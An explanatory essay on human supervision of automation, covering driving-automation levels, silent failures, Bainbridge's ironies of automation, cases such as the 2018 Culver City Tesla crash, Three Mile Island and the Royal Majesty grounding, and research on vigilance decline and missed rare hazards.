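# Human supervision of automation and why monitors miss the dangers the automation misses

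## What a human supervisor of automation is asked to do

In human supervision of automation, a machine does a task while a person, called the supervisor or monitor, watches it and stands ready to step in when it goes wrong. Automation here means any device or program that does work a person would otherwise do. Airline pilots supervise autopilots, and control-room operators supervise chemical plants. For about a decade, ordinary motorists have also supervised cars that steer and hold their speed by themselves.

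On the morning of 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S was following a large SUV or pickup in the carpool lane of a freeway in Culver City, California. The car's Autopilot was steering and controlling the speed. Ahead, a fire truck stood diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights flashing. Three to four seconds before the crash, the vehicle in front moved right to go around the fire truck. With nothing to follow, Autopilot sped up from 21 mph toward the 80 mph the driver had set. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the first collision warning came 0.49 seconds before impact, when the car was less than seven metres from the fire truck. The car hit it at about 31 mph. The driver did not brake or steer, and he told investigators that he never saw the fire truck. Nobody was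 injured.

This driver knew that the car did not fully drive itself and thought "Autopilot" an inaccurate name for that reason, though he also called the system reliable. He had not read the owner's manual, which warned about almost exactly this situation, in which a followed vehicle moves out of the way and a stationary one is behind it. The NTSB attributed the crash to his inattention and overreliance on the system, and also to a design that let him disengage from driving. Its investigators thought that an attentive driver could have avoided the truck or hit it less hard in the three or four seconds available, but nobody tested this.

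### Who watches the road

Engineers describe the driver's duty with a scale from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation everywhere. The scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a document by the engineering society SAE International that is usually called J3016. Only Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter for supervision, and they differ in who has to watch the road.

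At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches throughout. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout that explains the levels to the public, says the driver "must constantly supervise" and must steer, brake or accelerate as needed. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), on two collisions in which Fords struck stationary vehicles, describes this duty as including "detecting hazards and automation failures", so the driver must monitor both the traffic and the automation.

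At Level 3 the system does the whole driving task, including the monitoring, but only under limited conditions. The person in the driver's seat need not supervise but must take over when the system signals. Researchers call this signal a takeover request, and the term in J3016 is "request to intervene". The system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after giving it. A Level 4 system does not need a person to take over within the conditions it was built for. If something breaks, the car brings itself to a safe stop.

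To illustrate Level 3, SAE International (2021) describes a system built for freeway traffic jams that comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle. The system issues a request to take over, and the person drives around the obstruction. The scene in Culver City was similar, with an emergency vehicle blocking a lane in heavy traffic, but the car was Level 2 and issued no request. A system can issue a request only when it detects that it is in difficulty. If a Level 3 system misses a danger, nobody in the car is responsible for watching for it, whereas at Level 2 the driver is.

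The SAE levels are based on the role a person is supposed to play, whatever that person actually does, so a driver who has stopped monitoring "still has the role of driver", as SAE International puts it. J3016 only defines terms, so classifying a car as Level 2 is no evidence that its driver can do what Level 2 requires. Phil Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, says safety at this level depends on whether the supervisor can intervene effectively when needed, which he calls "easier said than done". Others complain that the levels are unclear to the people who have to use them. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the scale and found mismatches with what those groups understand and need. The scale remains in common use, however, and the study concluded that a clearly better one would be hard to devise.

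### Announced, silent and hidden failures

How hard the supervisor's job is depends a good deal on how the automation fails. In an announced failure, the system detects that it has reached a limit or broken down and alerts the person, typically with a takeover request. The person may have been doing something else, but now knows that there is a problem and that they have to handle it.

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, define a silent failure as any case in which the automation fails without an explicit alert to the driver. The system may have malfunctioned, reached a limitation it cannot detect, or misclassified or failed to classify something on the road. They give the example of a lane-keeping system that loses one edge of its lane and starts to follow some other marking, so that the car drifts off smoothly. No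 warning sounds because the sensing and processing needed to trigger it have themselves failed. On a strict reading, Culver City falls outside the definition, since an alert did sound. But it gave the driver only half a second, which is too short to do anything useful, and the car gave no sign of trouble while a rescue was still possible.

Automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects, as Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about industrial plants. Suppose a controller keeps the liquid in a tank at a fixed level, and the tank springs a slow leak. The controller opens the inlet valve a little wider, and the gauge continues to read normal. As the leak grows, the valve opens further. The level begins to fall only when the valve is fully open, so a person watching the gauge gets no warning until the controller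 can no longer compensate.

In February 1985, one of the four engines on China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, lost power at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The uneven thrust began to pull the aircraft to one side, and the autopilot applied more and more opposite roll to keep the wings level. The crew knew about the engine but did not realize how close the autopilot was to the limit of the correction it could apply. The aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before the pilots recovered it. All 274 people on board survived.

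This difference affects what a supervisor should look at. In Culver City, the evidence was clearly visible through the windscreen. With the leaking tank, the reading the operator cares about is correct and the evidence is how far the valve has opened, so watching the gauge more carefully would not help. Bainbridge thought that the automation should track unusual movements like the valve's, and that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A sudden, total breakdown is relatively easy to spot.

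### Bainbridge's argument

Hidden failure takes up only a few lines of her paper, which is mainly about how automation changes the job of the person who stays behind. Much later research starts from that argument. In a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Barry Strauch found that 1,800 scholarly works had cited the original by late 2016, and he judged that the problems it described were still unsolved. Her paper reports no experiment of its own. She reasons from other people's studies and from practice in the plants, so the strength of her argument depends on how sound each step is.

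A designer may regard the human operator as unreliable and want to remove as much of the operator's work as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Designers often give little thought to how anyone would perform these tasks. The main ones are checking that the automatic system is working properly and, when it is not, taking over or fetching someone more experienced.

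The company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, and now the operator has to check that it is doing the job well. A computer following fully specified rules is faster than a person and takes more variables into account, so nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. And if the computer was brought in because human judgement fell short, the operator has no good standard for accepting one decision and rejecting another. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. She added that people cannot keep up effective watch for long over a display where very little happens, which was already known from vigilance research. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

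Taking over from the automation is no easier than monitoring it. A practised operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching may handle the controls like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction. Knowledge of the plant fades in the same way. The supervisor also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor who must act at once has no time to do this.

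Operators take over when something is wrong, and an abnormal process takes more skill to control than a normal one. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, skills their successors would never acquire. Operators seem to have felt the loss themselves. At one plant she knew of, they switched the process to manual on the night shift unless management was present. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need help, may require the most spending on training, because the work itself gives operators almost no practice.

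Two of these difficulties also apply to driving a car: watching something that nearly always works, and having to act suddenly after not being in control. Other parts of the argument apply less well. The argument about checking decisions applies where the machine's judgement is better than the person's, but any driver who looks can see that a fire truck is blocking the lane better than the 2018 Autopilot did. Loss of skill may also matter less for motorists who still do much of their driving by hand.

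Bainbridge was stricter about timing than the definition of Level 2. She saw no useful role for a human rescuer when a failure runs its course within a few seconds and without warning; the driver in Culver City had three to four seconds. In her view, such a process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the expense. If engineers cannot provide one, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Her example was a nuclear reactor.

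### The four steps of a rescue

A supervisor who saves the situation has to get through four steps, and each depends on the one before.

1. The supervisor must have information that reveals the danger.
2. The supervisor must be attending to that information.
3. The supervisor must recognise that the situation calls for action, and that the automation is not about to deal with it.
4. The supervisor must act in time, and with enough skill that the action helps.

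Failure at any one of these steps is enough to prevent the rescue. In Culver City, the information was available once the vehicle in front had pulled aside, but the rescue failed at the second step. The driver had coffee and a bagel with him and may have been changing the radio, and a witness thought he was looking down at a phone or some other device. He did notice the vehicle ahead change lanes, which might have made an attentive driver wonder why. If he had seen the truck, he would still have had to decide whether the car was going to brake by itself, as it had been doing behind slower traffic, and then brake or swerve in the time left. With the leaking tank, even a perfectly attentive operator fails at the first step, because the gauge shows nothing wrong.

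The chances of failure at each step also compound. If a supervisor succeeds at each of four steps nine times out of ten, given success at the steps before, the chance of a complete rescue is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. Roughly a third of the dangers get through, although no single step looks bad. These figures are invented, but the same multiplication applies to any others. Improving one step cannot raise the overall success rate above what the remaining steps allow. For example, a camera that keeps a driver's eyes on the road does not help a driver who sees a truck and trusts the car to stop.

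A takeover request gives the supervisor a better chance of handling a failure. It draws attention with a sound or a light and makes clear that something is wrong and that the supervisor has to act. The supervisor still has to identify the danger and respond in time. When the automation fails silently, the supervisor has to do all of this without help and without a signal to begin.

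## What the supervisor can know that the automation does not

To catch a danger that the automation misses, a supervisor needs information that reveals that danger, but can know far less than the automation overall. Bainbridge's remark about an impossible task suggests a stricter requirement. If nobody can check a decision without knowing what went into it, a person can usefully intervene only with information comparable to the automation's own. Most human supervision would then be hopeless, since no driver keeps track of the distance and speed of every vehicle nearby. But the driver in Culver City needed to know only that a fire truck was standing in the lane.

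### How often both miss

A joint miss is a danger that neither the automation nor the supervisor catches. Its probability is a product of two terms:

P(joint miss) = P(automation misses) × P(person misses, given that the automation missed)

How much a human supervisor helps depends on how often the person misses the dangers that the automation has already missed, and those may be unusually hard for anyone to catch. Suppose, with invented figures, that the automation misses 1 danger in 1,000 and that a person tested on the same mix of dangers misses 1 in 20. If their misses are independent, both miss 1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/20,000 of the dangers, so even a fairly unreliable person cuts the misses to a twentieth. But if the person misses half of the dangers that the automation misses, both miss 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1/2,000, which is ten times as many.

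An ordinary test of the supervisor does not show how many of the automation's misses the supervisor would catch. Suppose that out of 100,000 dangers, the automation misses 100 and the person, working alone, misses 5,000. Both would miss the same 5 dangers if their errors were independent, but they could share 50 if their errors were related. The person's overall score is the same in either case, because the 100 dangers the automation misses are a tiny part of the test. Telling the two cases apart requires testing people on dangers the automation really did miss. Those are rare, and engineers try to correct the automation once they find them.

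Fixing the failures a supervisor would catch can lower the supervisor's rescue rate. In the case with 50 joint misses, suppose engineers fix the 50 failures a person would have caught, such as those involving large vehicles parked in plain view. The automation now misses half as many dangers, but the 50 that remain are all joint misses, so the supervisor catches none of them. The engineers were right to make the change, since real supervisors are not always looking, but they can no longer assume that a supervisor will catch half of the automation's misses.

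The dependence between the supervisor's misses and the automation's usually has a cause one can look for, such as fog that blinds both or a broken gauge that both rely on. AI models that check one another can share errors too. Dependence can also make joint misses rarer. If the automation misses 1 in 1,000 dangers and the supervisor misses only 1 in 100 of those, both miss 1 in 100,000, well below the rate expected if their misses were independent.

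However, the formula counts only missed dangers. A supervisor who grabbed the wheel at every shadow would have very few joint misses but would cause crashes. Whether intervening does more good than harm depends on what the supervisor's information adds to the automation's.

### When an override can improve a decision

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell examined when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. His result implies that if a supervisor has only a degraded copy of the machine's information, and the machine uses its own information well, the supervisor's overrides cannot improve decisions on average.

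Suppose a remote supervisor watches a blurred copy of the sharp picture that a car's software receives. When the sharp picture looks clear, something still blocks the lane once in 10,000 times. On one occasion when it looks clear, the blur makes a shadow look like a truck, and the supervisor wants to brake. The chance of an obstruction is still 1 in 10,000, because the blur comes from the video link and has nothing to do with the road. The software has already used everything in the sharp picture. If braking hard was a bad idea before the blur appeared to show a truck, it still is, and a supervisor who turns out to be right is right only by luck.

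The machine could follow any rule that a person could follow using the degraded copy, by degrading its own information in the same way and then applying the rule. The machine's best possible decisions are therefore at least as good as the person's.

This leaves three ways for an override to help. The person may have different data. A driver hears a siren that the car has no microphone for, or a doctor asks a patient about medicines that nobody has entered in the record. The person may also interpret the same data better, as an attentive human might have done in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an automated Uber test car detected a pedestrian but kept misclassifying her. Blackwell's limit does not apply when the machine uses its information badly, so a person may recognise a truck even in the blurred picture when the software has missed it in the sharp one. Finally, the person may have different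 aims. A navigation program that minimises travel time will send a car past a school to save ten seconds, but a driver with the same map and time estimate can reasonably prefer the main road.

In each case the person has something that the machine lacks or misuses, but does not need to know more than the machine overall. Blackwell's theorem also implies that, unless the person's information is a degraded copy of the machine's, the person could make at least one decision better with it than the machine could with its own, although that decision may never arise in practice.

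### Tests of whether experts add information

Researchers can test whether a supervisor uses information the automation lacks without knowing what that information is. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents such a test, using patients who arrive at an emergency room with bleeding in the gut. The standard Glasgow-Blatchford risk score uses a few facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. Doctors' decisions about whom to admit also depend on other things, which might be real information or whim.

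The test pairs patients who are identical on all nine inputs to the score, then swaps the doctors' decisions within each pair. For example, if the doctors admitted the first patient and discharged the second, the altered record shows the first discharged and the second admitted. If the doctors relied only on the nine inputs and chance, a swap should improve the record about as often as it worsens it. Repeating this over many pairs, with random swaps each time, shows how often chance alone would have done as well as the doctors.

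Among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine of the score's inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair usually made no difference, because the doctors had treated both patients alike or both had fared alike. The swap made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The doctors could tell apart patients whom no algorithm limited to those nine inputs could have distinguished.

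Yet the doctors' decisions were less accurate than the score. In the full sample of 3,617 patients, they admitted 86 percent, although only about 42 percent needed it, and their decisions were right 55 percent of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 was right 60 percent of the time and caught 98 percent of the patients who needed a hospital, compared with the doctors' 99 percent. Anyone who compared accuracy alone would have concluded that the doctors had nothing to offer. I would draw only a narrow practical lesson from this.

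The nine inputs are a small part of the patient data a computer could use, and a model trained on the whole medical record might capture some of what the doctors knew. Alur and colleagues also do not account for the possibility that the doctors' decisions affected what happened to the patients afterwards. And these doctors were examining patients themselves, but a doctor who only watched a program sort patients might never learn that one of them takes blood thinners, which the score does not include.

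Because the paired patients match on every input, the test detects only whether a doctor uses information outside those inputs. It would miss a doctor who interprets the same nine numbers better than the algorithm does. To detect better interpretation as well, Alur and colleagues suggest pairing cases that receive the same prediction from a particular algorithm. A person who can still tell those cases apart knows something the algorithm either did not receive or did not use.

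Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) point out in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that information the automation lacks helps a supervisor only if it changes what someone does. Suppose a model puts the chance that a patient needs admission at 60 percent, and a doctor's examination will move it to either 30 or 90 percent, which are equally likely. If sending home a sick patient is as bad as admitting a healthy one, the hospital should admit above 50 percent. The examination is then valuable because a result of 30 percent means the patient goes home instead of being admitted. If sending home a sick patient is five times as bad, the hospital should admit anyone above one in six, about 17 percent. The doctor still learns a good deal from the examination, but the hospital admits the patient at either 30 or 90 percent, so the decision doesn't change.

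One study proved that the value of consulting a person equals the average loss from sticking with the machine's choice after hearing from the person. The loss is zero whenever the machine's choice is still the best one given the person's information. The study then estimated this value for five radiologists and an image classifier checking 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, which gave 25 pairings of reader and condition. When misses and false alarms were weighted equally, consulting the reader tended to be worth more on images where the reader added more predictive information, and this held in all 25 pairings. When false alarms were weighted five times as heavily as misses, consulting the reader had any value in only 7 pairings. Even among the images on which reader and classifier disagreed most, about 97 percent gave no reason to change the classifier's decision.

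The experiment treated the majority view of the other four radiologists as the correct answer for each image, so an error that most of them shared would have counted as correct. It therefore provides little evidence about joint misses, but it does show why the costs matter in deciding which cases a person should review. Seeing a fire truck in the lane would change almost any driver's decision, whereas a vague sense that the traffic looks heavy usually would not.

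### A light that repeated the command

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

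The plant had installed this light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The light was little use against a repeat because it showed the control system's command, not the valve's position. According to IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, "A 'command to close' signal is not an adequate proxy." Operators who relied on the light to check whether the valve had closed were using only information the automation already had.

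Other instruments did not share this fault. BTW Media lists unusually hot drain pipes, rising radiation in the containment building, a sump filling with water and falling coolant pressure. These signs came from the physical plant, so an operator could have used them to discover that the light was misleading. But more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind. The written emergency procedure also failed to say that coolant would keep escaping until someone shut a second valve, the block valve.

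The operators also did great harm by overriding the emergency pumps, which had started automatically and were forcing water into the reactor. Fearing that the system was filling up completely, they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They had misinterpreted the water level in one tank, the pressurizer, which can rise while the reactor is losing coolant. It had done so in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, where the same type of valve also stuck open. The President's Commission concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve open.

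### A ship with a second opinion on board

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna had come loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed. It kept sending these estimates to the autopilot, which no longer corrected for wind and current. More than 34 hours later, the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket with 1,509 people on board, about 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt.

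The GPS receiver had chirped for one second and then displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters, in a room behind the main console. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. The officers seem to have trusted an alarm that was supposed to sound if the position data went bad. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) explains why it did not sound. The alarm compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own estimate and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was dead reckoning, both estimates used the same heading and speed, so they drifted from the ship's true position together and stayed within 200 metres of each other.

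The officers' own check had the same weakness. Every hour they plotted the ship's position by hand on a paper chart, as the captain required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart matched the electronic map.

The ship's officers had independent information from a second receiver, which used Loran-C, a system of radio stations on land. When the ship went aground, this receiver showed the correct position. On the open sea near Bermuda, the navigator expected Loran to agree with the GPS only to within half a mile or a mile, while a working GPS was accurate to about 100 metres. Loran was still easily accurate enough to reveal an error of 17 miles. The officer on the last watch said he considered Loran a backup and did not use it to verify the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to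 reconcile with a drift that had been growing for more than a day. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

At about seven in the evening, the chief officer saw an object on radar where he expected a buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but glare on the water kept him from confirming it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck some 17 miles to the west and happened to appear at the expected time and place. The glare was unrelated to the broken cable and did not last. After dark, the lookouts reported high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket and not normally visible from the traffic lanes, and later blue and white water ahead. The officer on watch acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He had not seen the next buoy either, though he told the captain that he had.

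The investigators thought the ship might have avoided the accident if the autopilot had compared GPS with Loran and sounded an alarm when they disagreed. In general, it is hard to justify a human supervisor by pointing to a second instrument, because if that instrument produces an electronic reading, engineers can often connect it to the machine, which can then compare the two sources continuously. The lookouts' reports would have been harder to replace in 1995.

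### Cameras and eyes in the same glare

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a partial automation system that uses only cameras to monitor the road. Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021. Sun glare, fog and dust can impair the cameras, so Tesla added software that is supposed to detect the problem and warn the driver.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened investigation PE24031 in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. When it closed that stage of the investigation in March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed, the driving system did not detect common conditions that impaired its vision, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In some, it had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never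 detected it. These failures were silent because the system detected neither the obstacle nor its own impaired vision.

Tesla began work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not necessarily mean it would have prevented them. Tesla did not suggest that the update would have made a difference in the other six. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

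The agency then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In its opening summary, NHTSA raised concerns about both the original and the updated software and listed six more incidents to examine. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall (Electrek, 2026). The investigation was still open on 6 August 2026, when NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the agency's 24 requests.

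In low visibility, the driver's information may well fail along with the car's. Elon Musk defended the removal of radar by arguing that "humans drive with eyes", in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Even if that argument justifies using cameras, it raises a problem for supervision, because it means that the car and the driver supervising it depend on the same kind of light. Fog thick enough to hide a stopped car from the cameras may hide it from the driver too. Glare may affect them differently, since a driver can lower the visor or shift position, and the sun may not strike the eyes and the cameras equally.

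Drivers can usually tell when they are dazzled or in fog, and they can slow down for that reason alone, even if they cannot see an obstacle. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software often failed to detect that its own vision was degraded. To use their advantage, though, drivers have to suspect that the cameras cannot see well either. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known this, or that they were responsible for stepping in. In the same letter, NHTSA quotes a Tesla post claiming that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks why a 2024 update changed the degraded-vision alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

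We cannot tell from these nine crashes how often drivers fail when the cameras do, because in all nine both the cameras and the driver missed the danger. A driver who noticed the fog, took over and drove on safely had no crash to report, so the count leaves out the cases where drivers caught what the cameras missed. It may also leave out some crashes, since Tesla told the agency that limits in its data prevented it from identifying them all consistently.

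## Why attention falls when the automation works well

In clear weather, a driver usually has the information needed to catch what the car misses, as the driver in Culver City did. Catching it then depends on attention, which three separate effects weaken. Performance declines over a long watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the low-prevalence effect, people miss rare targets more often than common ones, even while looking straight at them. People also check a machine less once it has proved reliable, sometimes less than its reliability warrants, which is called complacency. Better automation tends to worsen all three effects because it gives the supervisor long stretches when nothing needs doing.

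### The clock test

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching a screen for small blips. They had extensive training and strong reasons to do well, but they missed more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, he built a simulated radar display called the Clock Test. A pointer moved around a blank dial in small steps, about one a second, and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. People watched it for two hours and pressed a button whenever they saw a double jump, which happened about 12 times every half-hour (Gizmodo, *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*). Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour, then more slowly.

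Many later experiments found the same decline, often with at least half of it in the first 15 minutes. Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive made no difference.

Researchers still dispute the cause, partly because a watcher can miss a signal for several reasons. Psychologists separate these reasons with signal detection theory, which assumes that every event gives the watcher some amount of evidence, and that the watcher reports a signal when the evidence passes a threshold called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average evidence from signals and from non-signals, measured in standard deviations. If sensitivity falls, the watcher confuses the two more often. If the criterion becomes stricter, the watcher can still tell them apart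 as well as before but needs more evidence to report a signal, so correct detections and false alarms both become less frequent. A watcher who daydreams or looks away reports nothing for a while, and the resulting scores can look like a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes how opinion has swung between these possibilities. Most experiments before 1980 found a stricter criterion and little or no loss of sensitivity. A meta-analysis of 42 later studies found a loss of sensitivity in most of the conditions it covered. Critics replied in 2016 that many modern tasks produce almost no false alarms. When the criterion tightens in such a task, false alarms can hardly fall any further, so only detections drop, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. In 2022, another group reanalysed a large dataset,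 allowing for moments when people failed to respond at all, and found evidence of lapses rather than a loss of sensitivity.

Researchers also disagree about why this happens. According to the overload account, watching is hard work that uses up attention faster than the brain can restore it. McWilliams and Ward (2021) give an underload account in *Underload on the Road*, arguing that partial automation on a highway gives drivers so little to do that they stop engaging with the road. A third explanation is that people begin a watch overestimating how often signals will come, and report fewer as they learn the true rate. The 2025 review concludes that no single explanation will cover all the results and that several of these processes probably operate at once. That seems right, but it complicates car design, since an exhausted driver needs less to do and a bored one may need more.

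### Forty minutes in a car that drives itself

The psychologist Eric Greenlee and his colleagues tested whether the decrement appears in automated driving. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants watched for hazards from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. They also found the job demanding and stressful.

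Rice University's *Warning* (2019) summarises the group's second experiment, with 60 licensed drivers. The simulated car drove itself down a straight road in fog, past other cars waiting at junctions. About one in 19 of the waiting cars stuck out slightly into the lane. The drivers knew the automation could not detect this hazard, and their only task was to press a button when they saw one. The detection rate was at best close to 88 percent even in the first ten minutes, and accuracy dropped by 7 to 21 percent over the whole drive. Drivers detected fewer hazards when the waiting cars came faster, or when they could not predict which side the next car would be on. Greenlee and colleagues took this as evidence of overload, since bored drivers should have done better with more to look at.

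The experiment shows that willing people miss hazards they know the automation will not catch, and that they miss more after ten minutes than at the start. It gives weaker evidence about the cause. False alarms fell along with detections, so the drivers had at least partly become more cautious about pressing the button. They may have been too ready to press it at first because hazards had been twice as common in the practice drive. Greenlee and colleagues also reported some loss of sensitivity, but they measured it with A′. Simulations in *The vigilance decrement* show that A′ can fall when only the criterion for responding has changed.

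The task was also very different from ordinary driving. A waiting car appeared every two or four seconds and vanished after a third of a second, and the drivers never braked or steered. A driver on a motorway sees far fewer hazards and usually has longer to look at each. A review by Cabrall et al. (2016) had already found that experiments on driving vigilance had little in common with the classic tasks that produce the decrement.

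Drivers' attention may also decline over 40 minutes of manual driving, so a decline under automation doesn't show that automation caused it. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Greenlee's group compared manual driving with partial automation. Averaged over 40 minutes, hazard detection did not differ significantly between the two. But it fell more steeply under automation, where drivers raised more false alarms as time passed and became worse at telling hazards from harmless events. The evidence for a problem specific to automation is therefore the steeper decline, which matters most on long drives.

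Lee and colleagues, at the University of Leeds, measured how drivers took control of a car, which is harder than pressing a button. In a motion-based simulator, 48 drivers each drove through a town four times, twice by hand and twice with their hands off the wheel while automation steered and held the speed. Each drive lasted about nine minutes and contained six events. In three, a pedestrian stepped out or an oncoming car turned across the driver's path, and in the other three the same pedestrian or car stopped short. The researchers told the drivers that the automation could not detect or respond to any hazard.

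The drivers looked at the hazards about equally early whether or not the car was driving itself. In one of the six events they looked earlier under automation, which Lee and colleagues suspect was chance. But they acted later under automation. The table gives the average time of the first braking or steering in the three events that became real hazards. Zero is the moment when the pedestrian stepped out or the car began to turn, so a negative number means the driver acted before that moment.

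| Event | Driving by hand | Under automation |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | −0.58 s | 0.39 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s | 0.66 s |
| Oncoming car turning | −1.64 s | −0.59 s |

The pedestrian from the left stepped out two seconds before a collision would have occurred, so a delay of almost a second used up nearly half the available time. Drivers supervising the automation were also less likely to slow down or steer for pedestrians who ended up staying on the pavement. Lee and colleagues call this pattern reactive, in contrast to the proactive responses of people driving manually.

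Part of the gap may come from how Lee and colleagues measured a reaction. They counted any turn of the wheel over two degrees, which someone steering through a town by hand may make anyway. Still, the difference is large and appears in all three events. The drivers didn't look late, so that cannot explain it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the drivers may have been waiting for the car to respond despite the instructions, or that they needed extra time to get their hands back on the wheel. Either way, the delay arose at the third or fourth step of the rescue. The drives were too short, and the events too frequent, to show much about what happens after an hour without problems.

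### Missing what rarely happens

People are more likely to miss a hazard when hazards are rare, even if they are not tired and are looking in the right place. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed people dashboard camera clips lasting a third of a second. Some clips came from just before the driver braked or swerved for a hazard, such as an animal, a pedestrian or a suddenly braking car. After each clip, participants reported whether they had seen a hazard and were told whether they were right.

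Participants missed 18 percent of the hazards when half of the clips contained one, and 40 percent when only 4 percent of the clips did. In a further experiment with 32 people, the miss rate was 37 percent when one clip in ten contained a hazard and 57 percent when one in a hundred did. The 57 percent figure is rough because each person saw only five hazards at that rate, but across the experiments people missed a larger share of the hazards when hazards were rarer.

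The participants had not become worse at seeing hazards. Their false alarms also fell, from 9 percent when hazards were common to 1 percent when they made up 4 percent of the clips, and sensitivity hardly changed. They had adopted a stricter criterion. For someone who simply wants to be right as often as possible, this is reasonable. Signal detection theory gives the best rule, which is to report a hazard when

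(probability of the evidence if there is a hazard) / (probability of the evidence if there is none) > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the proportion of scenes that contain a hazard. If the two kinds of error are equally costly and half of the scenes contain a hazard, the right-hand side is 1, and any evidence that favours a hazard is enough. If only one scene in a hundred contains one, it is 99. An observer with a sensitivity of 2.3, about what these participants had, would then make the fewest errors overall by missing roughly 80 percent of the hazards. At a rate of one in two, the same observer would miss about 13 percent. By this standard the participants who missed 57 percent were actually too willing to report a hazard.

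On a real road, missing a hazard is more serious than braking for nothing. If it is 99 times as bad, that offsets the rarity of hazards that appear one time in a hundred, and a driver should be as ready to react as if hazards appeared half the time and both errors were equally bad. But the criterion seems to depend mostly on how often hazards appear, and little on how serious a miss would be. Kosovicheva and colleagues told half of the people in the 1 percent experiment about the effect and asked them to guard against it, which did not measurably help. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed the same data using other drivers' ratings of how dangerous each clip looked. People missed fewer of the most dangerous hazards overall, but in the main experiment they still missed at least twice as many of them when hazards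 were rare.

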